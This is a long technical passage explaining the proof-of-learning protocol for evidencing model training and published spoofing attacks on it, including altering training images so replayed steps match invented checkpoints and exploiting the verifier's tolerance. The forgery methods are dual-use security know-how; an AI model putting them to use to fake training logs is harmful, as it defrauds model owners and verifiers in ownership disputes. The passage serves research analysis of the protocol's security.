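# Spoofing attacks on proof-of-learning

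## The proof-of-learning protocol and what counts as forging it

Proof-of-learning (PoL) is a protocol that lets someone who trained a machine-learning model offer evidence that they did so. During training, they keep a log of the model's weights at regular intervals and the data used between them. A verifier can later rerun part of the training and compare the resulting weights with those in the log. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed the protocol in *Proof-of-Learning* and argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as training the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, and Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, have since published forgeries that take less work. All seven of the protocol's designers also worked on the 2022 paper.

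A finished model is a long list of numbers with no record of where it came from, so a thief's copy is identical to the owner's. The protocol therefore uses the training history to tell them apart. The owner's model passed through thousands of intermediate versions, of which the thief has seen only the last.

Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning for two uses. The first is an ownership dispute, in which the party claiming to have trained the model (the prover) shows its training log to a court or other trusted body (the verifier). The second is outsourced training, in which a model's owner spreads the work over other people's machines and wants to know that the weights they send back came from the steps the owner ordered, and not from a broken or malicious worker. Here the worker is the prover and the owner is the verifier. Neither use covers a common kind of copying, in which somebody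 trains an imitation on a model's answers to queries, because the owner's log doesn't connect the imitation with the original.

### Training as a sequence of steps

The weights of a neural network are the numbers that fix its output for any given input. Training usually begins with random weights and improves them by stochastic gradient descent. At each step the trainer takes a small batch of examples, measures the model's average error on them (the loss), and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

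$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, \nabla \hat{L}_t(W_t)$$

Here $W_t$ is all the weights at step $t$, $\hat{L}_t$ is the average loss on that step's batch, $\nabla$ is the gradient (the direction of steepest increase), and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales each update. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights.

The main test case in Jia and colleagues and in both attack papers is ResNet-20, a small image classifier with about 270,000 weights. It trains on 50,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, each 32 by 32 pixels and belonging to one of ten classes. With batches of 128 pictures, an epoch takes 390 steps, and 200 epochs take 78,000.

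### Why a repeated run ends somewhere else

The verifier cannot rerun a stretch of training and expect identical numbers on an ordinary GPU set-up, because of rounding. Computers store real numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions affects the result. In single precision, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first addition rounds away the 1, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1.

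A GPU splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and different hardware combines the partial sums in different patterns, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B*. Results can also vary between runs on the same GPU. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists two causes: software that picks its algorithm by a quick speed trial, and atomic operations, in which each lane adds its share to a common total whenever it finishes. GPU models also differ in the number and size of their computing units, so programs divide the same multiplication differently, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024).

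These discrepancies sit in the last digits, but each training step starts from the weights that the previous one left, and Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, describe how such errors build up in iterative programs. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, measured the effect on a larger relative of ResNet-20. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 fifty times with the same random seeds, which fix the starting weights and the order of the batches, and fifty times with different seeds. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.020 with the same seeds and 0.027 with different ones. About 74 percent of the usual spread, in other words, remained after they had removed every source of randomness that a seed controls. (In terms of variance the share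 is nearer 55 percent, which is still a lot for rounding.)

Most training libraries have a deterministic mode that forces the same result on the same machine, and *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports that it adds 20 to 30 percent to training time. This mode does not guarantee the same result on different hardware. According to PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2018), identical seeds may give different results on a CPU and a GPU, and reproducibility is not guaranteed across platforms or releases.

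Engineers can now remove the noise altogether, with varying overhead. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that every step repeats bit for bit on processors and GPUs from several makers. This took about five times the computing resources of well-tuned ordinary training. *CertiSum* (2026) describes a method in a four-bit number format that keeps training identical across AMD and NVIDIA chips and often runs faster than ordinary 16-bit training. The training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, is deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). In 2021, however, Jia and colleagues took the noise as given. They also wanted the check to work when prover and verifier use different hardware, so they built a protocol that tolerates small differences.

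### Hashes and commitments

The protocol also uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash. *Training Witnesses* (2026) makes the usual assumption that no attacker with realistic computing power can find two different inputs with the same hash.

A hash can therefore serve as a commitment. If a trainer publishes the hash of a file today and reveals the file next year, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the file has not changed. Until then, the hash does not disclose the contents, provided the trainer first mixes a random string into any data that an outsider could guess. A digital signature identifies the publisher, and a timestamp records the date.

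Commitments work well for training data, which stay the same from one machine to the next, but badly for weights that a verifier has to recompute on noisy hardware, because one differing bit produces an unrelated hash. Jia and colleagues therefore rejected the idea of storing a chain of hashes instead of full checkpoints, though it would have saved a great deal of space.

### What the prover logs

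The log has four parts:

- the weights, saved every $k$ steps, where $k$ is the checkpoint interval;
- for every step, the indices of the training examples in its batch;
- for every step, a hash of those examples (Jia and colleagues call it a signature);
- the settings, such as the learning rate, the optimizer, the loss function and the architecture.

The prover encrypts the log with the verifier's public key, so that nobody else can copy it, then signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. A thief who submits the same log as his own will have a later timestamp. The training data need not be public. In what Jia and colleagues call lazy verification, the prover publishes only hashes of the data and hands over particular batches when the verifier asks for them. Because the hashes are published first, a dishonest prover can't wait to see which steps will be checked and then invent data to fit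 them.

Many models start from an earlier model rather than from random weights. The prover must then supply a log for the earlier model too, and so on back to a random start. Without this chain, a thief could train the stolen weights for a few more steps, log those steps honestly and describe the stolen weights as a lucky starting point.

### How the verifier checks the log

After confirming the signature and decrypting the log, the verifier proceeds in four stages.

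1. **Test the starting weights.** If the prover claims a random start, the first checkpoint should look like a sample from one of the standard distributions that practitioners use for the purpose. The verifier applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each layer. For every value $x$ it computes the share of the layer's weights that lie below $x$, and compares it with the share that the claimed distribution predicts. The largest gap between the two is the test statistic. If a genuine sample would rarely show so large a gap, the log fails.
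2. **Rank the updates.** An update is the difference between two consecutive checkpoints. In each epoch the verifier measures the size of every update and selects the $Q$ largest. This is top-Q checking.
3. **Replay.** For each selected update the verifier confirms that the data match their hashes, loads the checkpoint $W_t$, and runs $k$ steps of training with the logged batches and settings. The result is $W'_{t+k}$.
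4. **Compare.** If the distance between $W'_{t+k}$ and the logged $W_{t+k}$ exceeds the tolerance $\delta$, the verifier rejects the whole log.

The test of the starting weights is sensitive. Jia and colleagues applied it to the early steps of training ResNet-20 and found that, on average, at least one layer failed at a significance level of 0.01 after seven steps, when the model was about 10.5 percent accurate, hardly better than guessing among ten classes. Twenty independent layer tests at that level would reject an honest start about 18 percent of the time ($1 - 0.99^{20}$), so a real verifier would want a stricter threshold for each layer. The test checks only the distribution of values in a layer, not which connection has which value.

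Top-Q checking relies on a guess that forged logs contain unusually large updates. Honest updates tend to be small because large ones overshoot, but a forger who has to get from a random start to the stolen weights without training will probably need a large jump somewhere. With $k = 100$, the ResNet-20 log contains 780 updates, and a verifier who instead checked 200 of them at random would miss a single false one about three times in four.

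The two parameters $k$ and $Q$ also settle what everyone pays. For $E$ epochs of $S$ steps the log contains $ES/k$ checkpoints and the verifier replays $E \cdot Q \cdot k$ steps. With $k = 100$ and $Q = 1$, the ResNet-20 run needs 78,000 / 100 = 780 checkpoints, besides the final weights, and 200 × 1 × 100 = 20,000 replayed steps. At four bytes per weight a checkpoint takes 1.08 megabytes. For other intervals the same arithmetic gives:

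| Checkpoint interval $k$ | Checkpoints | Storage | Steps replayed ($Q = 1$) | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 200 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 7,800 | 8.4 GB | 2,000 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 780 | 0.84 GB | 20,000 | 26% |
| 390 (one epoch) | 200 | 0.22 GB | 78,000 | 100% |

The last column, $Qk/S$, is also the share of the log that the verifier examines, so a verifier who does a quarter of the work leaves three quarters of the updates unchecked. Jia and colleagues recommend the epoch-long interval to avoid extra storage, since many trainers save a checkpoint every epoch anyway, but at that interval even $Q = 1$ means repeating the entire run. Zhang and colleagues chose $k = 100$ for their experiments because it leaves the verifier some choice. An epoch of 390 steps has room for three whole intervals, so $Q$ can be at most 3, and $Q = 3$ means replaying 60,000 steps.

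Lazy verification gives private data limited protection. The verifier sees an expected share of $1 - (1 - Qk/S)^E$ of the dataset over $E$ epochs. For $k = 100$ and $Q = 1$, each epoch exposes a new random selection of about a quarter of the data, and after 200 epochs the verifier has seen practically all of it.

### Where the tolerance has to lie

Everything in the fourth stage depends on $\delta$. The reproduction error is the distance between a logged checkpoint and the verifier's own version of it:

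$$\varepsilon(t) = d(W_{t+k}, W'_{t+k})$$

The distance $d$ may be Euclidean ($\ell_2$) or one of several alternatives. The noise causes some reproduction error even in an honest log, so $\delta$ must exceed the largest such error, or the verifier will reject honest provers.

For an upper limit Jia and colleagues use the reference distance, $d_{\text{ref}}$. They train two models independently, with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and batch orders, and measure how far apart the final weights lie. Two parties with no connection to each other would end up about this far apart, so a tolerance of that size would accept weights that have nothing to do with the replayed steps. The condition is therefore

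$$\max_t \varepsilon(t) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

For ResNet-20, the Euclidean reference distance is 71.43. Fang and colleagues repeated the measurement and got 71.47. They also found that the weight vectors are only about 55.5 long, so the vectors of two independent models are nearly at right angles.

The reproduction errors below are fractions of the reference distance unless otherwise stated. When Jia and colleagues replayed single steps of the ResNet-20 run, the largest error was 0.001. When they replayed all 78,000 steps continuously, from the same starting weights and with the same batches, the error was 0.955, so noise alone had made the second run differ from the first almost as much as an unrelated model would. The library's deterministic mode reduced this error to 0.569, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and it did not help for ResNet-50.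 The protocol therefore compares only short stretches of training, never the whole run. At $k = 100$, Zhang and colleagues measured an honest error of 0.033, or about 2.4 in absolute terms.

So in the example $\delta$ may lie anywhere between 0.033 and 1, a thirtyfold range. The limits also cover different amounts of training, 100 steps for the lower and 78,000 for the upper. A verifier who set $\delta$ close to 1 would accept, in a single interval, a discrepancy as large as that between two complete and unrelated runs. Fang and colleagues therefore restate the condition with $\delta$ far below the reference distance. It is hard to say in general how far below, because honest error varies with the hardware, architecture, dataset, interval and learning rate. Jia and colleagues suggest calibrating $\delta$ before verification starts, offer the average size of a few training updates as a rule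 of thumb, and mention that the law might prescribe a range.

### What a forgery must cost, and what the forger knows

Jia and colleagues set two requirements on cost, and count both computation and storage. Write $C_T$ for the cost of training, $C_V$ for the cost of verification and $C_A$ for the cost of any attempt to produce an acceptable log other than by honest training. On average, checking must cost no more than training, and forging no less:

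$$\mathbb{E}[C_V] \le \mathbb{E}[C_T] \le \mathbb{E}[C_A]$$

In computation, the example with $k = 100$ and $Q = 1$ comfortably meets the first requirement, since verification takes 20,000 steps and training takes 78,000. The second requirement, which is the security claim, allows for other people producing a log, because anybody can train a model from scratch and log the process. A log counts as a spoof only if it passes verification and takes fewer resources to make than honest training.

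Proof-of-learning resembles proof-of-work, used in Bitcoin, in which a party shows that it has spent computing effort by solving a puzzle. The puzzles exist only to require that effort, and checking a solution takes very little computation. In proof-of-learning, the prover would have done the training anyway, but checking each step takes the verifier as much computation as the original training step.

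In the 2021 threat model, the attacker has the final weights and the whole training dataset, which he may alter. He also knows the architecture, loss function, optimizer and other settings. He does not have the intermediate checkpoints or the prover's randomness, which means the starting weights, batch order, seeds and hardware noise.

Fang and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows $\delta$, $Q$ and the rule for selecting updates. This seems inconsistent with their appendix, where they object to Zhang and colleagues assuming knowledge of $\delta$ because a verifier has no reason to reveal it. Assuming that the attacker knows these values seems better, since a tolerance or a value of $Q$ prescribed by law would be public. Fang and colleagues make a stronger argument that the verifier must set the checkpoint interval $k$, because a prover could otherwise choose a long interval, which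 would raise the honest reproduction error and with it the tolerance.

### Four kinds of spoof

Jia and colleagues distinguish four things that a forger might try to make:

- A **retraining-based spoof** is an exact copy of the prover's own log, which the attacker reconstructs without having seen it.
- A **stochastic spoof** ends at the same final weights by a different path, and every update in it is valid, meaning that honest training could have produced it.
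- A **structurally correct spoof** also ends at those weights and passes verification, but at least one of its updates is one that honest training could not have produced.
- A **distillation-based spoof** is a valid log for a slightly different model that performs as well as the stolen one.

Noise makes exact reconstruction infeasible, and timestamps would expose a copy submitted late. Fang and colleagues set distillation aside and concentrate on structurally correct and stochastic spoofs. A structurally correct spoof exploits the verifier's tolerance for error and its practice of checking only a few updates, so a better check might catch it. No check would expose a stochastic spoof, because every step in it is valid. Whether a stochastic spoof can exist depends on whether knowing the end of a training run reduces the computation needed to find a valid sequence of training steps that leads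 to it.

The literature uses these labels inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues call their forgeries stochastic because the logs differ from the prover's and pass verification, while Fang and colleagues class the same forgeries as structurally correct. The 2021 definition gives some support to both. It counts a log as valid if the verifier can reconstruct it in full, but on noisy hardware a verifier can only reconstruct a log to within the tolerance. If passing the check were enough to make a log valid, however, no invalid log could pass, and the third category, structurally correct forgeries, would be empty.

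## The 2021 argument that forging costs as much as training

Jia and colleagues argued that a forger cannot make an acceptable log with less computation than training takes. They divided forgeries by the direction the forger works in. He can start from the stolen weights and run training backwards until he reaches something that looks like a random start, or start from random weights and try to steer training towards the stolen ones. They offered two theorems about entropy, some experiments and a conjecture about the computation required as evidence against the backward route. Their case against the forward route relied mainly on an experiment with a log spliced together from two honest runs.

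### Entropy and exact copies

The entropy of a random quantity $X$ is the average number of bits needed to describe its outcome:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. Ten independent flips have ten bits and $2^{10}$ equally likely outcomes. The conditional entropy $H(X|Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $Y$.

Jia and colleagues add a noise term $z_t$ to the training step, to stand for the effects of hardware and low-level software:

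$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \nabla \hat{L}_t(W_t) + z_t$$

They hold the batches fixed and assume that the noise is independent from step to step and has the same distribution at each. The next weights then depend only on the current ones (the Markov property), and every step adds the same uncertainty, $H(z)$. Given the starting weights, a run of $T$ steps has entropy

$$H(W_1, \dots, W_T \mid W_0) = T \cdot H(z)$$

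According to the first theorem, the entropy of a training run grows linearly with its length, so the number of possible runs grows exponentially. If the noise had only two equally likely values at each step, the 78,000 steps of the ResNet-20 run could follow $2^{78{,}000}$ different paths. A forger has no realistic chance of guessing the prover's exact log, which rules out the retraining-based spoof.

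Jia and colleagues also used the theorem to explain why a verifier must check short stretches of training. Their measurements do support this practice. The error for a whole ResNet-20 run was 0.955 by Euclidean distance and between 0.769 and 0.974 by three other measures, so the choice of measure did not matter much. Replaying one epoch at a time produced a smaller error than the 0.569 of the deterministic whole run, with no loss of speed or accuracy. The learning rate made little difference until they raised it to 1, probably because training becomes unstable at that rate.

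These errors do not follow from the theorem, however, because entropy measures the number of possible paths and not the distance between them. In a simple bowl-shaped loss landscape, gradient descent would keep pulling disturbed weights back towards the same minimum. Repeated runs would then stay close together, even though the number of distinct paths would grow just as fast as in the theorem. The wide drift between ResNet-20 runs is a property of deep networks that Jia and colleagues established by experiment.

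Their assumption about the noise is also doubtful. Fang and colleagues later called it oversimplified. Zhang and colleagues found that honest reproduction error is usually larger early in training than late, which is hard to square with noise that has the same distribution throughout. (Their measurements cover 100 steps at a time, so some of the difference may come from the way training amplifies noise.)

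Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, replaying single steps of four fairly small networks. When they turned off the software's automatic choice of GPU routines and replayed the log for LeNet, an image classifier, on the same model of GPU, the error was exactly zero. In that case $H(z) = 0$, so the entropy in the theorem does not grow. Replaying the same log on a different GPU gave an error of about $10^{-6}$, but this is a fixed difference between two deterministic machines, not a fresh random draw at each step.

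Even on noiseless hardware, a forger who wants an exact copy would still lack the starting weights and batch order, which the prover keeps secret. Jia and colleagues remarked that less noise would help their scheme, since the verifier could then reproduce training more closely. Noise makes the log harder to copy, but it also means the verifier must accept checkpoints that are only approximately right.

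### The entropy of a reversed run

A forger who works backwards knows $W_t$ and wants the weights $W_{t-1}$ that came before. He knows neither the noise in that step nor the gradient, because the trainer computed the gradient at $W_{t-1}$. Jia and colleagues therefore write the uncertainty of a backward step as a sum:

$$H(W_{t-1} \mid W_t) = H(z) + H(\eta \nabla \hat{L}(W_{t-1}) \mid W_t)$$

Their second theorem is that a backward step has at least as much entropy as a forward one, since entropy cannot be negative, and strictly more if several different earlier weights could have led to $W_t$. They suspected that deep networks do have several paths through the same weights, because results varied widely when they ran training backwards, but they left a rigorous check to later work.

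The sum is not valid in general. It treats the noise and the gradient as independent once $W_t$ is known, whereas $W_t$ ties them together: anyone who knows $W_t$, $W_{t-1}$ and the gradient can work out the noise by subtraction. The correct relation follows from writing the joint entropy of the two checkpoints in both orders:

$$H(W_{t-1} \mid W_t) = H(z) + H(W_{t-1}) - H(W_t)$$

A backward step is more uncertain than a forward one only if the range of possible weights narrows as training proceeds, and it is less uncertain if the range widens.

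Jia and colleagues also describe training as a stationary process, one whose statistics do not change over time. For such a process, $H(W_{t-1})$ equals $H(W_t)$, so the supposed extra entropy disappears. This matches the standard result that a stationary process is equally predictable in either direction (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2009, *Time's Barbed Arrow*). Training is not really stationary, since it starts from random weights and ends at trained ones. Jia and colleagues derive a weaker property, that the rule for getting from one step to the next stays the same. But even without stationarity, a complete run has the same entropy whether its checkpoints are read forwards or backwards, because reordering a list does not change the information in it. The second theorem therefore holds for a complete run, but only as an equality.

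A more generous reading is that the argument compares two different processes. Jia and colleagues call the reverse process "unconstrained", and the forger need not use the prover's batches. Because he can choose his batches freely, he may well have more possible paths back from $W_T$ than the prover had forward from $W_0$. On this reading, the extra entropy comes from that freedom of choice.

High entropy makes it hard to find one particular training path, but a stochastic spoof needs only some valid path from an acceptable start to the stolen weights. This freedom may even help the forger, because more valid paths give him more targets. If many paths are valid, the total number of possible paths is a poor guide to how long the search will take. The entropy theorems count possible paths but don't estimate the computation needed to find a valid one.

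Some evidence suggests that different data can lead to nearly the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes a search for alternative batches that produce the same update as the original batch, or a similar one. The match is not very close. When Suliman and colleagues tested such methods with every example in a batch replaced, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in ordinary 32-bit training. These methods also start from the true checkpoints, which a thief does not have, so we can learn little from them about how much computation it takes to find a path from the final weights alone.

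### What it costs to invert a step

For the cost of running backwards, Jia and colleagues turned to the equation the forger has to solve. Leaving out the noise, the earlier weights must satisfy

$$W_{t-1} - W_t - \eta \nabla \hat{L}(W_{t-1}) = 0$$

The unknown $W_{t-1}$ appears twice, once on its own and once inside the gradient, and no known formula solves the equation for a deep network. A numerical root finder starts from a guess for $W_{t-1}$, evaluates the left-hand side, corrects the guess and repeats. Each evaluation requires a gradient, which accounts for most of the computation in a training step. Even a forger whose first guess is right needs one evaluation to confirm it, so inverting a step by this method takes at least as much computation as training for a step.

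In practice, forging a proof by inverting training steps takes much more computation than training. Jia and colleagues compared three root finders on a very small model and chose Newton–Krylov, which converged fastest. They used it to invert 50 training steps of LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, and repeated the experiment 35 times. The solver needed at least ten times as many gradient evaluations as training did.

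A forger might try to compensate by taking fewer, larger backward steps. In the same experiments, learning rates above $10^{-4}$ made the errors rise quickly after a few steps, so the resulting logs were not valid.

On ResNet-20, 50 inverted steps gave a reproduction error of 0.048, compared with 0.001 for honest single steps. A verifier who sets the tolerance just above the honest error would reject the inverted log. But the 2021 condition allows any tolerance between the honest error and 1, and the log would pass the comparison at 0.05. The experiment is therefore evidence against inversion only if the verifier chooses a tolerance below 0.048.

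The forger also needs a believable starting point. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 for 50 steps, inverted 50 steps, and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the resulting weights. The average p-value was 0.044, but the lowest was about $10^{-28}$, and the verifier rejects a log if even one layer fails. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, even the average was below $10^{-12}$. This is good evidence that plain inversion does not lead back to a random start, especially since the start was only 50 steps away and a real forger would have to invert tens of thousands. But the procedure did not aim for an acceptable start, so the experiment doesn't show whether a forger could reach one by choosing backward steps to pass the test.

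### A conjecture about each step

Jia and colleagues conjectured that inverting a training sequence with numerical root-finding methods will always take at least as much computation as training the same model. They said they knew of no way to prove it. In their abstract, however, they wrote that their analyses and experiments "show" that a forger must do at least as much work as gradient descent requires. This claim is stronger and covers every kind of forger, and Zhang and colleagues objected that it came without a proof.

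Fang and colleagues later described this idea as a hypothesis that gradient calculations behave like one-way functions, such as cryptographic hashes, which are easy to compute and infeasible to invert. But finding an input that gives a chosen hash should be beyond any realistic computer, whereas the solver inverted LeNet-5 steps, at small learning rates, using some tens of times the computation that training takes. A factor of ten is more than enough to make forging take more computation than training if the forger has to invert as many steps as the prover trained, but it may not be enough if he can use far fewer.

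Suppose that training takes $T$ steps, the forged log has $T'$ steps, and each forged step costs $c$ times as much as a training step. The forger saves computation whenever

$$c \, T' < T$$

The root-finding argument establishes that $c \geq 1$, so forging a log takes at least as much computation as honestly producing one of the same length. This would imply that forging takes at least as much computation as the original training only if $T'$ had to be as large as $T$, but the 2021 protocol sets no minimum length. With $c = 10$, forging any log shorter than 7,800 steps takes less computation than the original training.

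Jia and colleagues recognized that a forger would want a shorter log, so they tested larger backward steps, but those tests cover only inversion. Zhang and colleagues designed a forgery that uses no inversion and takes 31 gradient computations per step. This is many times the minimum that the bound sets for a step, yet by their count the whole forgery still takes less computation than training if the log has fewer than about 2,516 steps (78,000 / 31).

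### Splicing two honest runs

A forger who works forwards can fine-tune the stolen model (train it a little further) and log those steps honestly, but his log begins at weights that fail the test for a random start. So he also briefly trains a fresh model from a random start and puts that log in front. The combined log has an acceptable beginning, a useful model at the end and valid updates everywhere except at the join, where the weights jump from the fresh model to the stolen one.

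Jia and colleagues built such logs for both of their test models. They fine-tuned the finished model for one epoch and trained a new model for varying numbers of steps, saving a checkpoint at every step. They then compared the jump between the two models with the largest honest update. The jump was far larger than any honest update and about as large as the reference distance, as one would expect of two unrelated models.

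Top-Q checking finds such a jump even with $Q = 1$, because it is the largest update in its epoch, and the verifier replays the largest update first. When she runs one ordinary training step from the fresh model's last checkpoint, the result is far from the stolen weights. For a log of 200 epochs with a checkpoint at every step, the whole check takes 200 training steps.

Random checking with the same amount of computation would almost certainly miss the one false update. A verifier who replays one randomly chosen update in each of the 200 epochs can catch it only in the epoch that contains it. That epoch has 390 updates, so her chance is 1 in 390, or about 0.26 percent.

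The experiment is good evidence that top-Q checking works against a forger who covers the whole distance in one jump. It does not test a forger who spreads the distance over many small updates so that none stands out, or one who adds legitimate updates larger than the false one. Jia and colleagues mentioned the second possibility themselves.

### Steering towards the stolen weights

A forger could avoid the jump altogether if he could make an ordinary run end at the stolen weights. The simplest way is to add a term to the loss that penalises distance from them:

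$$\hat{L}(W'_t) + d(W'_t, W_T)$$

Here $W'_t$ is the forger's model at step $t$ and $W_T$ is the stolen one. Jia and colleagues point out that the verifier needs the loss function to replay the steps, so the forger would have to include the stolen weights in his settings, even though the run would supposedly not have produced them yet.

The attacker might instead hide the steering in the training data by altering the examples until ordinary training on them leads to $W_T$. Jia and colleagues argued that no gradient-based method can do this, because the distance $d(W'_t, W_T)$ does not depend on the examples $x$ in the batch and so has zero gradient with respect to them. In their experiments, gradient-free methods needed far more evaluations than training did.

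The claim about the gradient is true of the current weights, which are already settled when the forger picks the batch. It is not true of the next weights, which do depend on the batch:

$$W'_{t+1} = W'_t - \eta \nabla \hat{L}(W'_t; x)$$

The distance from $W'_{t+1}$ to $W_T$ therefore changes with $x$, and a forger can calculate how, though this requires second derivatives of the loss. Zhang and colleagues did this later the same year. Their first attempt, which aimed a batch directly at the stolen weights, did not get close enough to pass, so Jia and colleagues may have been right that this kind of steering is hard. But their reason was wrong, and a forger can use the same kind of derivative for an easier goal than reaching $W_T$ in one step.

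### Methods that go in neither direction

Jia and colleagues held that working backwards and working forwards are the two realistic ways to obtain an ordered sequence of checkpoints. A third way is to write down all the checkpoints first, without any training, and then look for data or settings that make the verifier's replay agree with them. Zhang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both forged proofs this way. The conjecture about root finding does not apply to these forgeries, so it could be true even though the protocol is broken.

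The requirement that $\mathbb{E}[C_T] \le \mathbb{E}[C_A]$ applies to every strategy a forger might use, including those nobody has thought of, so a list of failed strategies cannot establish it. Demanding an unconditional proof would be unfair, since cryptographers do not have one for their hash functions either and rely on assumptions that many people have tried hard to break over many years. The assumption behind proof-of-learning was new in 2021, and most of the attempts to break it had come from the researchers who proposed it. Fang and colleagues later stated the assumption formally and concluded that a proof would require answers to open questions about how deep networks learn.

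## The first forgery, 2021–2022: altering training data to fit invented checkpoints

In 2021, a few months after the protocol appeared, Zhang and colleagues forged its logs by altering the training data. Their forger invents a list of checkpoints, then changes the training images until the verifier's replay matches the list. The 2021 threat model allows this, since the attacker has the whole dataset and may modify it. The hashes in the log do not prevent the forgery, because the forger alters the images before hashing them.

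The method borrows from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually pictures, altered slightly so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. To find the alteration, an attacker computes how the model's loss changes with each pixel and adjusts the pixels accordingly, without changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues adjust pixels in the same way, but to control where a training step on the altered pictures takes the weights. They first tried to reach the stolen weights in one step, which failed. They then found that it was enough for a step to leave the weights almost unchanged.

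### One batch that jumps to the stolen weights

The jump attack (Attack I in their paper) begins like the spliced log that top-Q checking catches. The forger trains a fresh model honestly for $T'-1$ steps, where $T'$ is much smaller than the original number of steps, and then has to get from $W_{T'-1}$ to the stolen weights $W_T$ in one more. To hide the join, he alters the last batch, $X$, so that the replayed step ends at $W_T$. If $R$ is the change to the pixels, he looks for the $R$ that minimises

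$$d\big(W_{T'-1} - \eta \nabla \hat{L}(W_{T'-1}; X+R),\; W_T\big) + d(R, 0)$$

The first term is the distance between the weights after the training step and the stolen weights, and the second keeps the alteration small. The expression already contains a gradient, so adjusting $R$ by gradient descent requires second derivatives of the loss.

This forgery would take very little computation if it worked. A forger could train for 99 steps, alter one batch and submit a log of 100 steps. Top-Q checking would not catch the forgery, because replaying the suspicious update would reproduce it. But it is hard to make the optimisation converge, and Zhang and colleagues concentrated their experiments on their other two attacks. Fang and colleagues also failed to make the jump attack converge.

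Zhang and colleagues were inspired by deep leakage from gradients, a technique that reconstructs a private training image from the gradient it produced. The technique starts from a random image and adjusts the pixels until its gradient matches the known one. A solution is guaranteed to exist because a real image produced that gradient. The forger has no such guarantee, since no batch ever produced the change in weights between his invented checkpoints.

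Fang and colleagues explain the failure by counting dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, while an update to ResNet-20 has about 270,000, so altering an image can produce only a tiny subset of the possible updates. Pixel values are also limited to whole numbers from 0 to 255, whereas weights vary continuously.

A training step uses a whole batch, so the comparison with a single picture is misleading. A batch of 128 pictures has 128 × 3,072 = 393,216 adjustable numbers, more than the 270,000 weights, and 88 pictures would already be enough. The argument is stronger for the batches of 10 that Zhang and colleagues used in most of their experiments, which have 30,720 adjustable numbers, and for ResNet-50, which has over 20 million weights. Whole-number pixels matter less than they seem to, since the replay only has to end within the tolerance. Even enough adjustable numbers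 do not guarantee a solution, because the gradient has to point in the right direction in all 270,000 dimensions at once, and the pixels affect it only through a highly nonlinear network.

Later work on an easier problem also suggests that the jump is hard. Suliman and colleagues replaced examples in honest batches with different ones that should give a similar gradient. This was easier because their target was an update that a real batch had produced, and they left most of that batch in place. When they replaced one example in a hundred, in a low-precision number format, the error was about as large as the honest reproduction error or ten times larger. It was larger still when the dataset contained no suitable substitute.

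### Checkpoints closer together than the tolerance

The small-gradient attack (Attack II) exploits the verifier's tolerance, $\delta$. The forger alters the data so that $k$ steps of training from $W_{t-k}$ hardly move the weights. The verifier's replay then ends roughly where it started, and it passes if the next logged checkpoint, $W_t$, is within $\delta$ of that endpoint. The forger can therefore invent a chain of checkpoints from a random start to the stolen weights, each less than $\delta$ from the one before, and the log will pass.

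If each replayed step moves the weights by at most $\gamma$, the reproduction error is at most

$$d(W'_t, W_t) \le d(W_{t-k}, W_t) + k\gamma$$

If the tolerance is 2.4, about the honest error for $k = 100$, and the checkpoints are 2.0 apart, the replay can move by at most 0.4, or 0.004 per step. Zhang and colleagues require only that $\gamma$ be much smaller than $\delta$, but a guarantee needs the stricter per-step limit because a hundred small steps in the same direction can add up.

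To keep the steps small, the forger minimises the size of the gradient plus the size of the alteration. In practice, he alters each picture so that the model already classifies it correctly and with confidence, which leaves little to learn from it. This is much easier than the jump, because gradient methods are good at reducing the loss and he only has to change the pixels, not the weights. In a test on CIFAR-10, the average loss fell from 0.43 to 0.04 and the size of the gradient from 61.13 to 0.12, a factor of about 500. Zhang and colleagues compared randomly chosen pictures before and after the alteration and found the differences invisible.

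A model that guesses at random among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, so the model in that test must already have been fairly good. Near the random start, it should be harder to keep a checkpoint's weights from moving during training. Even so, when the verifier replayed every available interval, complete forged logs had lower errors than honest ones, so this attack does not depend on top-Q checking.

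Honest training could not have produced these updates, because the logged weights move towards the stolen model, while training on the logged data would leave them unchanged. This is why Fang and colleagues class the forgery as structurally correct, whereas Zhang and colleagues class it as stochastic.

### Sorting the random start

A chain that starts closer to the stolen weights needs fewer checkpoints. The honest error at $k = 100$ is 0.033 of the reference distance, so a chain that starts as far away as an unrelated model would need at least 1/0.033, or about 30, intervals to keep each one within that error. At 100 steps per interval, this is about 3,000 steps, and by Zhang and colleagues' count, forging that many takes more computation than honest training.

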